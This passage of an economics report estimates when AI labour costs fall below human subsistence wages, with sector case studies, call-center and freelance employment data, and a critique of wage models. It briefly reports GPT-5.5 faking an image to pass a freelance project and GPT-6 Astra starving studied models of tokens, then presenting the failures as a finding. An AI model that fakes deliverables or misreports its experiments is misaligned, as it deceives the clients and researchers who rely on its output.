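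Shortages can also keep prices up. Chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that demand still exceeds supply. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. When chips are scarce, the price of using one depends on what the highest bidder will pay, and better software may not lower it. A shortage of electricity has the same effect, since data centers cannot run chips without power. But supply is growing quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the chips companies are installing could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

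### The formula for the crossover date

If a cost C falls by a constant factor r each year, it is C / r^t after t years. Setting that equal to the subsistence cost S and solving for t gives

years to crossover = ln(C / S) / ln(r).

Suppose an hour of AI work costs $10, a round figure between the costs of unchecked and engineer-checked programming. To reach the World Bank's extreme poverty line, which comes to $0.55 per hour worked, that cost has to fall 18.2-fold. If it falls fivefold a year, this takes about 1.8 years (ln 18.2 / ln 5). An 18.2-fold fall is 4.18 halvings, which take 4.6 years at Du's 1.10-year half-life and 6.5 years at a 1.55-year half-life.

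| Estimate of the decline | Yearly fall | From $10 to $7.98 (US poverty guideline) | From $10 to $1 (strict US survival budget) | From $10 to $0.55 (World Bank line) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, fixed benchmark score | 13-fold | 1 month | 0.9 years | 1.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 5-fold | 2 months | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.3-fold | 2 months | 1.9 years | 2.4 years |
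| Du, cheapest models | 1.9-fold | 4 months | 3.7 years | 4.6 years |
| Zhu, whole market | 1.7-fold | 5 months | 4.5 years | 5.7 years |
| Du, mid-priced models | 1.6-fold | 6 months | 5.1 years | 6.5 years |

The crossover date depends more on the subsistence measure than on how fast the cost of AI work is assumed to fall. At the US poverty guideline, even the slowest estimated decline gives a crossover within about six months. In a country where the $0.55 line is worth $0.18 at the market exchange rate, the crossover takes 2.5 years if the cost falls fivefold a year and 6.4 years if it halves every 1.10 years. The poorest countries would therefore be the last where AI could undercut a subsistence wage.

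The starting cost matters less if prices fall quickly. Each doubling of it delays the date when the cost of AI work passes subsistence by the time prices take to halve, which is about five months if they fall fivefold a year but more than a year and a half at Du's slower rate. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the cost of a task that starts at $1,000 an hour when a model first manages it would reach $0.55 an hour in about three years. The formula gives no date for work that no model can yet do, because there is no starting cost.

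### Checking does not get cheaper with tokens

The formula assumes that the whole cost falls at the same rate. If people have to check the work, part of it does not. Let m be the part that falls, chiefly inference, and k the cost of human checking per human-equivalent hour. The total after t years is m / r^t + k, and the date becomes

years to crossover = ln(m / (S − k)) / ln(r).

Falling token prices can bring the cost of AI work below subsistence only if k is smaller than S. In the earlier programming example, an hour of work cost $1.73 in inference and $40 in checking by a $120-an-hour engineer. Even if inference became free, the $40 would remain. That is five times the hourly equivalent of the US poverty guideline, so falling token prices alone could not bring the cost of this job below subsistence.

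To get below $7.98, the engineer could spend at most four minutes checking for each hour of human work the AI replaces, compared with the 20 minutes needed in the example. The strict survival budget of $1 allows at most 30 seconds.

Better models can reduce checking in ways that cheaper tokens cannot. Suppose an agent completes eight-hour tasks half the time, and an engineer can still judge each attempt in 15 minutes. Each success then takes two checks on average, which cost $60, or $7.50 per human-equivalent hour, just under the guideline. If judging each attempt takes an hour, the cost rises to $30 per human-equivalent hour. A buyer could have a second AI system do the checking, so that this cost would fall with token prices too, but the buyer would have to accept the mistakes that both systems miss.

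So the table's dates are reasonable for work that needs almost no human checking, such as sorting messages or extracting figures from invoices, where an occasional error does little harm. They are much too early for work where a skilled person must approve each result.

### The floor set by chips and electricity

In the long run, the price of inference cannot stay below the cost of running the chips. A person uses 100 watts around the clock, which comes to about 440 watt-hours per hour worked. A leading AI chip draws several hundred watts, and cooling and other equipment can bring the total to about 1,000. At that power, a chip doing one person's work at one person's speed would use more than twice as much energy per hour worked as the person.

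The cost would be higher too. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the chip costs 10 cents an hour. A $30,000 chip that runs constantly for five years adds another 68 cents an hour, so hardware makes up most of the 78-cent total, which is already above the $0.55 line. Electricity also costs less than food per unit of energy, since even the cheapest starchy diet costs about 31 cents per kilowatt-hour in international dollars.

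A chip does not work at one person's speed, however, because it serves many users at once. What matters is how much work it gets through for each watt. Suppose it produces 2,000 tokens a second across all its users, or 7.2 million an hour. The energy and cost of a human-equivalent hour then depend on how many tokens the work takes:

| Tokens per human-equivalent hour | Human-equivalent hours per chip-hour | Energy for each | Chip and electricity cost for each |
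|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 36 | 28 watt-hours | $0.02 |
| 3 million | 2.4 | 417 watt-hours | $0.33 |
| 10 million | 0.72 | 1,389 watt-hours | $1.08 |

These illustrative figures vary widely with the number of tokens a job takes. A job that takes 200,000 tokens uses about a sixteenth of the energy a person needs per hour worked, and costs far less than any survival budget. A job that takes 3 million tokens uses about as much energy as the person needs. An agent that uses 10 million tokens costs more than the World Bank's poverty line, even if its developer makes no profit. If a shortage raised chip rent to $3 an hour, the same work would cost about $4.17.

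The floor is also falling, but more slowly than prices have. Gundlach and colleagues cite experiments in which energy efficiency on the same hardware improved 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025, or about 1.8-fold a year. Once competition had eliminated profit margins, the cost of the 10-million-token job would fall at about that pace, or faster if chips improved. At that pace, it would fall from $1.08 to $0.55 in a little over a year.

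## Which kinds of work AI already does for less, and what has happened to their pay

An AI system can attempt many kinds of computer work for a few dollars or less. The cost of finished work depends on how often the attempts succeed and who has to check them, and both vary a great deal between programming, customer support, translation, office work and physical work. For each kind, the cost of AI can be compared with the going wage and the cost of subsistence, which for an American is realistically close to $8 per hour worked.

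### Software

Programming has some of the best cost data. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave 17 AI models 21 real tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, and ran each task three times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs for $75, or $1.29 per successful run. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in as many for $120, and the older Fable 5 succeeded in 57 for $146. Fable 5.1 therefore costs less than a worker paid at the US poverty guideline ($7.98 an hour) on any task that would take a person more than ten minutes.

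Including the cost of human checking changes the comparison, as it did in the earlier programming example. If a $120-an-hour engineer spends 15 minutes checking each run, a solved task costs about $34. That is less than paying the engineer to do any task that would take more than 17 minutes by hand, but the cost per hour of human work replaced is below the poverty guideline only for tasks that would take more than four hours.

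AI already does well-defined programming for less than the going wage, and for less than the cost of subsistence when no skilled person has to review the code. It does worse on harder work. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but only a quarter of complex programming tasks involving inference software.

### Customer support

An American call center worker earns about $2,866 a month, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, or $17.20 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. If a support chat uses 50,000 tokens at $2 per million, and a person could handle three such chats an hour, the computing for a chatbot to do an hour of that person's work would cost $0.30.

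But chatbots pass some customers on to a person. If they handle a share p of the work on their own, an hour's worth of support costs $0.30 + (1 − p) × $17.20, which is below $7.98 only when p is above about 55 percent.

The industry's own forecasts suggest that AI has not yet brought the cost of customer support below subsistence. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that the chief executive of TaskUs, a large outsourcing company, has said AI agents could cut that cost by 25 to 50 percent. The same cut to an American worker's pay would bring it to between $8.60 and $12.90 an hour, which is below the going wage but above the poverty guideline. The chief executive also has reason to be optimistic about the savings, because TaskUs sells these services.

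Companies can also use AI to speed up their staff. A study published in 2025 found that an AI assistant helped customer support workers resolve 15 percent more issues an hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. At the same hourly pay, this lowers the labor cost per issue by 13 percent.

### Translation and writing

Translation may be the clearest case of AI costing less than human subsistence. Professional translators typically translate 2,000 to 3,000 words a day, or roughly a page an hour. A translated page is about 400 tokens, which cost less than half a cent at $10 per million output tokens. A reasoning model that used ten times as many tokens would cost four cents. Even the cheapest starchy diet costs a person 15 cents per hour worked.

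That is the price of an unchecked translation, which is enough for a product listing or an email from a foreign supplier. A professional needs to check the translation of a contract or a medicine leaflet. If a translator earning $30 an hour spends ten minutes checking each page, the cost rises to about $5 per human-equivalent hour. At 20 minutes a page it is $10, which is above the poverty guideline but only a third of the translator's pay.

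The same arithmetic applies to routine writing such as product descriptions. It applies less well to reporting or argument, where checking the text can take nearly as long as writing it.

### Office work

In 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a test built from the work of professionals in 44 mostly digital occupations, from real estate to journalism (Transformer, *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*). Experts with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks that would take a person four to seven hours. Other experts then spent about an hour per task comparing AI and human results without knowing which was which (One Useful Thing, *Real AI Agents and Real Work*).

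Even if the AI cost nothing and every attempt succeeded, an expert earning $60 an hour who spent one hour checking every four to seven hours' worth of human work would add $8.57 to $15 to the cost of each of those hours. Judging a single document may take less time than comparing two, but the checking would have to take well under an hour before the work cost less than an American's subsistence.

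Smaller office tasks are cheaper. Shrout (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 on Signal65 PINNACLE*, found that Fable 5.1 cost $2.46 per correct answer on a set of business tasks, nearly twice as much as Opus 5, although it made 42 percent fewer errors, weighted by seriousness. Models are also getting better at operating ordinary office programs. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, and took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7 percent and taken about 75 minutes.

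Whole projects are much harder for AI. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance jobs, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they total more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. The average project takes about 25 hours and costs $583, or $23 an hour. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

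When the index came out in 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Scale AI, which helped create the index, calculated that Manus would have earned $1,720, or about $287 for each of its six successes. That is half the average project price, so Manus mostly succeeded on the cheaper jobs. Nearly half of all failed submissions were below professional standard, and more than a third were incomplete or malformed.

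Less than a year later, Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. Each attempt had a spending cap of $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the others.

A client who gives every project to Fable 5 first and hires a freelancer when it fails saves the $583 fee 15.8 percent of the time, or $92 per project on average. Trying the AI first saves money only if an attempt, including the time to judge it, costs less than that. If Fable 5 tends to succeed on cheaper jobs, as Manus did, the limit is closer to $45. Most attempts probably cost less than the $150 cap, since the organizers set it high enough that few projects would reach it. Even so, the saving is small or negative after somebody has spent an hour inspecting the files.

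| Work | AI cost per success, before checking | Task length at which this falls below $7.98 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rails programming, Fable 5.1 | $1.29 | 10 minutes |
| Business tasks, Fable 5.1 | $2.46 | 18 minutes |
| Freelance projects, Opus 4.8, if every attempt spent its cap | $602 | 75 hours |
| Freelance projects, Fable 5, if every attempt spent its cap | $949 | 119 hours |

Replacing human inspectors with another AI did not work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it agreed with human judges on older models. On newer models, it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as people did, so more than half of the work it passed was unacceptable. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see that it was crude.

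The models were no less successful on the projects that took people longer. They could not transcribe music, which is quick for a professional, but they finished in minutes some jobs that take people hours. A client can't tell from a project's length whether AI can do it, which makes it harder to give AI only the work it does well.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or returned every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so few tokens that 22 percent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the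 models.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including those two. None met the employee standard on any task, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

An AI that scores 65 percent often does less than 65 percent of the job, because the parts it misses tend to be the difficult ones. An employee still has to find and fix its mistakes. If that takes a third of the usual time, the work costs about a third of the going wage plus the price of the AI, a total that is still above $8 an hour for most office salaries. But AI can also take over a task. Epoch AI removed simple chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

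These tests probably make AI look closer to replacing office workers than it is. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argued that the tasks in GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do the whole job. An accountant, for instance, also has to find out whether the client has forgotten to mention any accounts.

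### Physical work

All of these tests cover work done on a computer. Physical work also needs a machine with a body, and its hourly cost depends heavily on how many hours the machine runs. Suppose a general-purpose robot costs $30,000, needs $6,000 of upkeep a year and lasts three years, for a total of $48,000. It draws 500 watts, which adds about five cents an hour. A remote operator who earns $20 an hour and watches four robots adds $5 an hour to each. These are illustrative assumptions, and the result changes a lot with the robot's hours and speed:

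| Hours run per year | Speed compared with a person | Robot alone, per human-equivalent hour | With the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | Same | $2.72 | $7.72 |
| 2,000 | Same | $8.05 | $13.05 |
| 6,000 | One third | $8.15 | $23.15 |
| 2,000 | One third | $24.15 | $39.15 |

A robot that worked almost around the clock at human speed would cost less than an American's subsistence. If it worked normal hours at a third of that speed, it would cost more than most manual workers earn.

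Lifetime matters less than these two. If the robot lasted five years instead of three, its cost at 6,000 hours a year would fall from $2.72 to $2.05. The table also assumes that the robot can do the job. Factories have used robots to weld car bodies for decades because every car arrives in the same position. In that kind of work, machines cost less than the going wage long before today's AI. A plumber or a care worker faces a different room and a different problem each time. Until a robot can do such work to an acceptable standard, there is no cost per human-equivalent hour to compare with a wage.

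### Does AI cost more than hiring people?

Steve Hanke, a professor of applied economics at Johns Hopkins University, argues that businesses won't replace everyone with AI because it would cost more than employing people. According to TechSpot's *Economist Steve Hanke says AI won't destroy most jobs* (2026), he pointed to the "huge amounts of water, power, and physical capital" that AI needs. He also said it is a mistake to compare AI with ordinary software, which costs little to run once written, because AI costs money every time someone uses it.

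Some of the figures support him. On the Remote Labor Index, AI could easily cost more than the freelancers. Some OpenAI researchers run agents that can cost as much per day as employing 19 more researchers. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

But a large bill does not mean that the work is expensive. The agents at OpenAI would be cheaper than people if they did more acceptable work than the 19 researchers could, and nobody can tell from the bill whether they did. A task that isn't worth the price of the best model can often be done with one that costs a small fraction as much. Hanke is right that every use of AI takes electricity and chips, but if a job takes 200,000 tokens to match an hour of human work, they cost about two cents for that hour's work.

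The same article reports that SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, expects AI to cost $5 trillion a year through 2040. The world's workers earn around $60 trillion a year, so AI would need to do less than a tenth of their work to cover that cost.

Hanke's general claim is wrong for routine digital work, where AI already costs less than people. It describes complex projects reasonably well, but mostly because AI fails and people have to check its work, which could change faster than the price of electricity.

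### Why the same AI costs less than an American and more than a Filipino

AI companies charge about the same dollar price for tokens everywhere, but wages vary enormously. Rogelberg reports that call center workers in the Philippines earn between $243 and $1,948 a month, or $1.46 to $11.69 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. An AI system that cost $5 per human-equivalent hour would undercut the American worker at $17.20 and the best-paid Filipinos, but the worst-paid Filipinos would still cost less than a third as much as the AI.

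The cost of AI therefore falls below wages in rich countries first. By the formula for the crossover date, the cost takes about a year and a half to fall from $17.20 to $1.46 if it drops fivefold a year, or more than four and a half years at Zhu's rate for the whole market. In the meantime, poor countries may even gain jobs, since an American company that wants to save money can choose between a chatbot and a worker in Manila.

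The gap between pay and subsistence is also wider in the Philippines than in the United States. Prices there are about a third of American ones, so living at the World Bank's extreme poverty line costs roughly $0.18 per hour worked, an eighth of even the lowest call center pay. An American call center worker earns only about twice the US poverty guideline. Filipino workers could therefore accept proportionally much deeper pay cuts before their wages stopped covering survival, though their families would become very poor first.

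Checking complicates the order, because a worker who checks AI output earns a local wage. In the earlier programming example, an American engineer's checking added $40 to $1.73 of AI costs. An engineer abroad who earned $15 an hour would add only $5, and the total of $6.73 is below the American poverty guideline, even though a person still approves every result. Lower-paid checkers abroad could therefore put pressure on American pay sooner than AI alone would. Checking is also a source of new work for poor countries. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan suggests that Filipino workers could sell supervision of automated processes, complex support and financial analysis.

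### What has happened to jobs in call centers

Revelio Labs, a firm that builds workforce data largely from public online profiles, reported in October 2026 that call centers worldwide employed 5.3 percent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. In its 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

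The decline began in high-income countries, as the price comparison would predict, and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Revelio Labs also found that in middle-income countries, call center employment grew alongside other office employment until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, then stalled or fell while other office employment kept rising. This makes a general slump in office work an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out other causes particular to call centers, such as older kinds of automation or the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

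Half of the call center workers who changed jobs moved to other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less money. Only 10.8 percent moved into technical support, customer success or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. These figures don't show what happened to the pay of those who stayed.

The Philippine industry reports the opposite trend. Its trade association counted 1.68 million full-time workers in 2025, up 4 percent from 1.62 million, and revenue rose 6.9 percent to $33.9 billion (Ayeng 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). The association's president said this countered the idea that AI displaces jobs.

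The two reports can both be right, because the Philippines may be winning work from richer countries while the worldwide total shrinks, and the association's count also includes back-office work such as accounting and human resources. The association's members also have an interest in reassuring clients and investors. Punongbayan points out that a rising total does not show what employment would have been without AI.

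Revenue per worker rose by about 3 percent in 2025, so employment could grow only because revenue grew faster than that. The association expects revenue to grow 5.3 percent in 2026 and employment 2.8 percent. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes the same pattern of rising export revenue and slowing job growth. The wider outsourcing industry has also cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million, although the old target was always ambitious because it required growth of almost 10 percent a year.

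Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees a Jevons paradox in the Philippine figures, Rogelberg reports. The name comes from William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. By the same logic, cheaper customer service leads companies to offer more of it. But employment rises only if demand grows faster than output per worker. If AI let each worker handle twice as many calls, call centers would need more workers only if the number of calls more than doubled.

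Trade policy could make AI's effect even harder to isolate. American lawmakers have proposed a bill to discourage companies from moving call centers abroad, and clients might postpone expansion in the Philippines before any new rule takes effect. If growth there stops, AI will be only one possible cause. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reported in June that automation was already starting to replace some of the tasks outsourcing workers had handled.

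### What has happened to freelancers and other workers

Freelance markets should respond quickly to AI because clients hire for one task at a time and can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* compared freelancers on a large online platform before and after generative AI tools appeared in 2022. Afterward, those in more exposed occupations, including writing and editing, won about 2 percent fewer contracts and earned about 5 percent less than others. Experienced freelancers with good records and high prices fared no better, and some did worse. The effects are modest, but the tools studied were far weaker than today's.

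Programmers on the freelance platform Upwork did better. Those whose jobs were at least a quarter coding earned 11 percent more for the same jobs in mid-2025 than in November 2022, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). American consumer prices rose about 8 percent over that period, so most of the gain disappears if Upwork did not adjust for inflation. Demand for repetitive coding fell, but clients still wanted experienced developers for complex projects.

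Upwork also reports, in *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace*, that freelancers who do AI-related work earn over 40 percent more per hour than others. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects. People with scarce skills would probably earn more in any new field, so these findings are weak evidence about the pay of translators whose clients have left. Both companies also profit when clients believe that AI creates work.

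In Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey of Americans, a fifth of workers said AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was data analysis, reported by 7.1 percent of respondents. The results are self-reported, and losing a task to AI doesn't necessarily mean losing a job.

Payroll data show a clearer effect on young workers. According to The Straits Times, a Stanford study from August 2026 found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had lagged behind that of their peers in less exposed ones, mostly because employers hired fewer of them. The researchers described this as an early indicator that did not establish cause. In June that year, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment or unemployment,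 and the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited.

AI's effects on pay may appear before its effects on total employment. In September, Hale (2026, *Study provides 'early evidence'*) reported on research suggesting that AI could be holding back US wage growth and lowering living standards, even if it was not necessarily taking jobs. The claim is tentative, and inflation, interest rates and trade also affect wages. But Revelio Labs' call center data show one way this could happen. A worker who leaves a call center for a worse-paid sales job still counts as employed, but her wage has fallen.

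## How the cost of AI work caps human wages

An employer has no reason to pay a person more for an hour of work than it would cost to have AI do the same work to the same standard. That cost therefore caps the hourly wage for the work. The cap depends on the price of using a chip, which depends on what else people can do with chips.

### Two ways of doing the same work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, modelled an economy in which AI can do everything. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, starts from a list of every kind of work. People or computers can do each kind, and the amount that gets done is

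X = L + Q / α

where L is the hours people spend on it, Q is the computing power (compute) that goes into it, and α is the compute needed to replicate one hour of human work. Suppose an hour of bookkeeping takes 0.2 chip-hours, a chip-hour being one hour's use of a leading AI chip. Forty hours of human bookkeeping plus 10 chip-hours then make 40 + 10 / 0.2 = 90 hours' worth of bookkeeping. Each kind of work has its own α, which is infinite if no computer can do the work at all.

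Restrepo assumes that every α eventually becomes finite, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the world's compute grows without limit. The world's computers could perform about 10^15 calculations a second in 1980 and 10^18 in 2007, and he puts their capacity now at 10^21. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^16 to 10^18. To include physical work, he lets Q cover the energy machines use as well as computing.

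He also treats the human touch as a matter of cost. An AI therapist might need a great deal of compute to make up for not being human, but he doubts that many patients would insist on a person if the AI were always available and knew them perfectly. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of the paper, think no amount of compute can replace people in some work, such as sport, which people watch to see other people struggle and win. They add that the economy could keep growing anyway, as long as AI could do enough of the other work.

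### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot grow forever unless the amount of that work grows or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding and housing people, and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it is fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

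AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people ran power stations, the value of an extra hour of work there would keep rising as the rest of the economy grew. Eventually it would exceed the value of the compute that could do the job, and someone would move the compute there. Restrepo argues that comparative advantage does not prevent this, because a large enough producer ends up making some of everything.

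People can keep doing supplementary work permanently. Fortune (2026) reported a prediction that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough to bother with. The cost of compute still caps wages in these jobs, because companies leave the work to people only while it pays too little to justify automating it. If it takes three chip-hours to replicate an hour of pottery and a chip rents for $2 an hour, potters keep the work only while they earn less than $6 an hour.

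### Why compute and labor add up instead of multiplying

In today's economy, machines usually make workers more productive. A common model of this multiplies the inputs, for example Y = Q^0.4 × L^0.6. Doubling compute (Q) then raises the marginal product of an hour of labor (L) by 32 percent, and the wage rises with it.

Once AI does some of every kind of work, an extra hour of human work has a different value. If a bookkeeper works one more hour, 0.2 chip-hours become free for something else. Her hour is worth exactly what those 0.2 chip-hours can produce, so the economy can count her as 0.2 chip-hours. Everyone else's work converts in the same way, each kind at its own α. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, and total output then becomes

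Y = A × (Q + α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + …)

where A is the output that one more chip-hour adds. Any work that AI still leaves to people contributes a separate, limited amount.

In this formula, the wage is A × α, the compute-equivalent wage. Doubling the compute does not raise it, and it does not depend on what a worker needs to live on. People who can do several jobs earn the most in the one with the highest α, so the ceiling on their wage depends on the work they can do that is hardest for a computer to replicate.

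Labor's share of income shrinks toward zero because compute grows and the number of people does not. If all human work is equivalent to 100 units of compute and the world has 100 units of actual compute, workers receive half of all income. At 900 units they receive a tenth, and at 9,900 units a hundredth. The wage is the same in all three cases. Restrepo argues that total pay would exceed what workers earned before AI, since they could still produce without it. He concedes that the argument fails if they have to compete with AI for other scarce resources.

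Pay can also rise while labor's share of income falls. In a different model, from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers swap one input for another as relative prices change. More AI starts to cut labor's share when the elasticity reaches 1, but it doesn't start to cut the wage itself until the elasticity reaches about 3.

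### A derivation that gives a wage of zero

Some authors conclude that wages would fall all the way to zero. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, adds AGI to the stock of capital in a standard production function and derives the wage

w = β × A × (K + K_AGI)^α × L^(β−1)

where A is the level of technology, K is ordinary capital, K_AGI is AGI capital, L is human labor, and α and β are here just exponents, with β less than 1. He argues that companies will replace workers until L reaches zero, and that the wage then reaches zero as well.

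His equation implies the opposite. Because β − 1 is negative, a smaller L makes the last term bigger. Suppose β is 0.6 and the wage is $30 when everyone works. If only a tenth of the workforce remains, the wage is $75, and if only a hundredth remains, it is $189. More AGI capital raises the wage further. The total wage bill does go to zero, falling by three-quarters in the first case and by 94 percent in the second.

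The formula can't describe AI replacing people, because it multiplies human labor by capital. If human labor (L) were zero, output would be zero too, however many machines there were. Stiefenhofer avoids this by deleting the labor term when L reaches zero, which is the same as setting that term to one.

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *The Future of Work and Capital*, makes a similar mistake with a more flexible production function. He concludes that the wage falls to zero as AGI capital grows without limit. But in his own simplified expression, with the other inputs fixed, the wage rises with AGI capital, or stays constant when people and machines are perfect substitutes. The formula does support his claim that labor's share goes to zero when AI substitutes easily for people. Wages can fall when AI takes over tasks, but neither paper's equations show it.

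### What the ceiling is worth in dollars

The compute-equivalent wage for any kind of work is the number of chip-hours it takes multiplied by the price of a chip-hour. For work that takes 0.2 chip-hours per human hour, the ceiling moves like this:

| Chip rent per hour | Wage ceiling per hour | Comparable cost of subsistence per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| $0.78 | $0.16 | Cheapest starchy diet, $0.15 |
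| $2.00 | $0.40 | |
| $2.74 | $0.55 | World Bank extreme poverty line, $0.55 |
| $5.00 | $1.00 | Strict US survival budget, about $1 |
| $39.90 | $7.98 | US poverty guideline, $7.98 |
| $50.00 | $10.00 | |

The lowest rent is the earlier estimate of what a chip costs to own and power. The $2.74 rent is what customers were paying in mid-October 2026 for an hour of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised prices were higher, with a median of $3.53. At either price, the wage ceiling for this kind of work is too low for an American to live on.

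If the chip rented for $50 an hour, the same software doing the same work on it would support a wage above the poverty guideline. A chip might rent for that much if a drug company could use it to design medicines worth $50 an hour. Nobody would then rent it for accounting unless each hour replaced five hours of bookkeeping at $10 or more. Chips can thus be cheap to make and run without lowering wages, as long as they are scarce and have more valuable uses.

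Better software pushes the wage ceiling both down and up, because it gets more work out of each chip-hour. If a new model does bookkeeping with half the compute, the ceiling for bookkeeping halves at a given chip rent. But the new model probably also gets more done per chip-hour in other uses, so customers bid more for chips and the rent rises. One-year rental prices for the H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. That increase alone would have raised the ceiling on the 0.2-chip-hour job from $0.34 to $0.47, but the compute needed for a given job was falling at the same time.

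A bookkeeper who can also care for old people has a higher wage ceiling. If AI needs six chip-hours to replicate an hour of care, and a chip rents for $2 an hour, the ceiling is $12 an hour.

High rents are unlikely to protect wages forever. If a chip that costs 78 cents an hour to own and run rented for $50 an hour, its owner would make a large profit, and companies would build more chips and data centers. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, expect compute to earn very high returns at first and then, after an adjustment that could take a long time, the same return as other capital. If rents settled at 78 cents, the wage ceiling in the example would be 16 cents, which barely buys enough starch to stay alive. The ceiling could stay higher only if chips remained scarce because of a limit that investment can't remove, such as the supply of land or energy.

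Restrepo's model does not settle this, because it takes compute growth as given and leaves out the cost of producing compute. Thompson and colleagues consider this a serious gap. They note that ordinary microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. Specialized chips like those used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits.

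### Gradual and sudden falls in pay

Restrepo describes two extreme ways for the economy to reach the wage ceiling. In a compute-binding transition, AI can already do the work, but chips are too scarce to use for it. In an algorithm-binding transition, chips are plentiful and companies automate each task as soon as a model can do it.

Suppose an insurance assessor earns $60 an hour, and AI needs 0.2 chip-hours to do an hour of her last remaining task. In the compute-binding case, chips might rent for $400 an hour, so replacing her would cost $80 an hour and she keeps her job. As companies build more chips, the rent falls to $300, and AI costs the same as she does. After that, her pay falls in proportion to the rent, reaching $50 when chips rent for $250.

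In the algorithm-binding case, chips rent for $5, but no model can do her task. She earns $60 because only people like her can do it. When a new model can do the task, the ceiling on her pay immediately drops to $1.

Whether compute or algorithms limit automation also affects wages before that last task is automated. When compute is the limit, companies first automate the tasks that need the least compute. A worker's pay dips while people move out of an automated task, then recovers because growing compute makes the tasks they move into more valuable. Total wages rise throughout. When algorithms are the limit, people whose tasks AI can't do yet may earn large premiums for a while, others lose income abruptly, and total wages can suddenly rise or fall.

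Current prices look more like the algorithm-binding case, at least for office work. If AI needed 0.2 chip-hours to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, compute would cost more than a $30 hourly wage only if chips rented for more than $150 an hour, and they rent for about $3. Most office workers keep their pay because AI makes mistakes, needs checking or can't do some part of the job, and a better model could quickly remove any of these obstacles. On-demand chips sold out in early 2026, but a shortage at $3 an hour doesn't protect many wages.

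Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit AI on some tasks and ability to limit it on others. They also cite an estimate that, for many visual tasks AI could already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Pay can collapse before AI does everything

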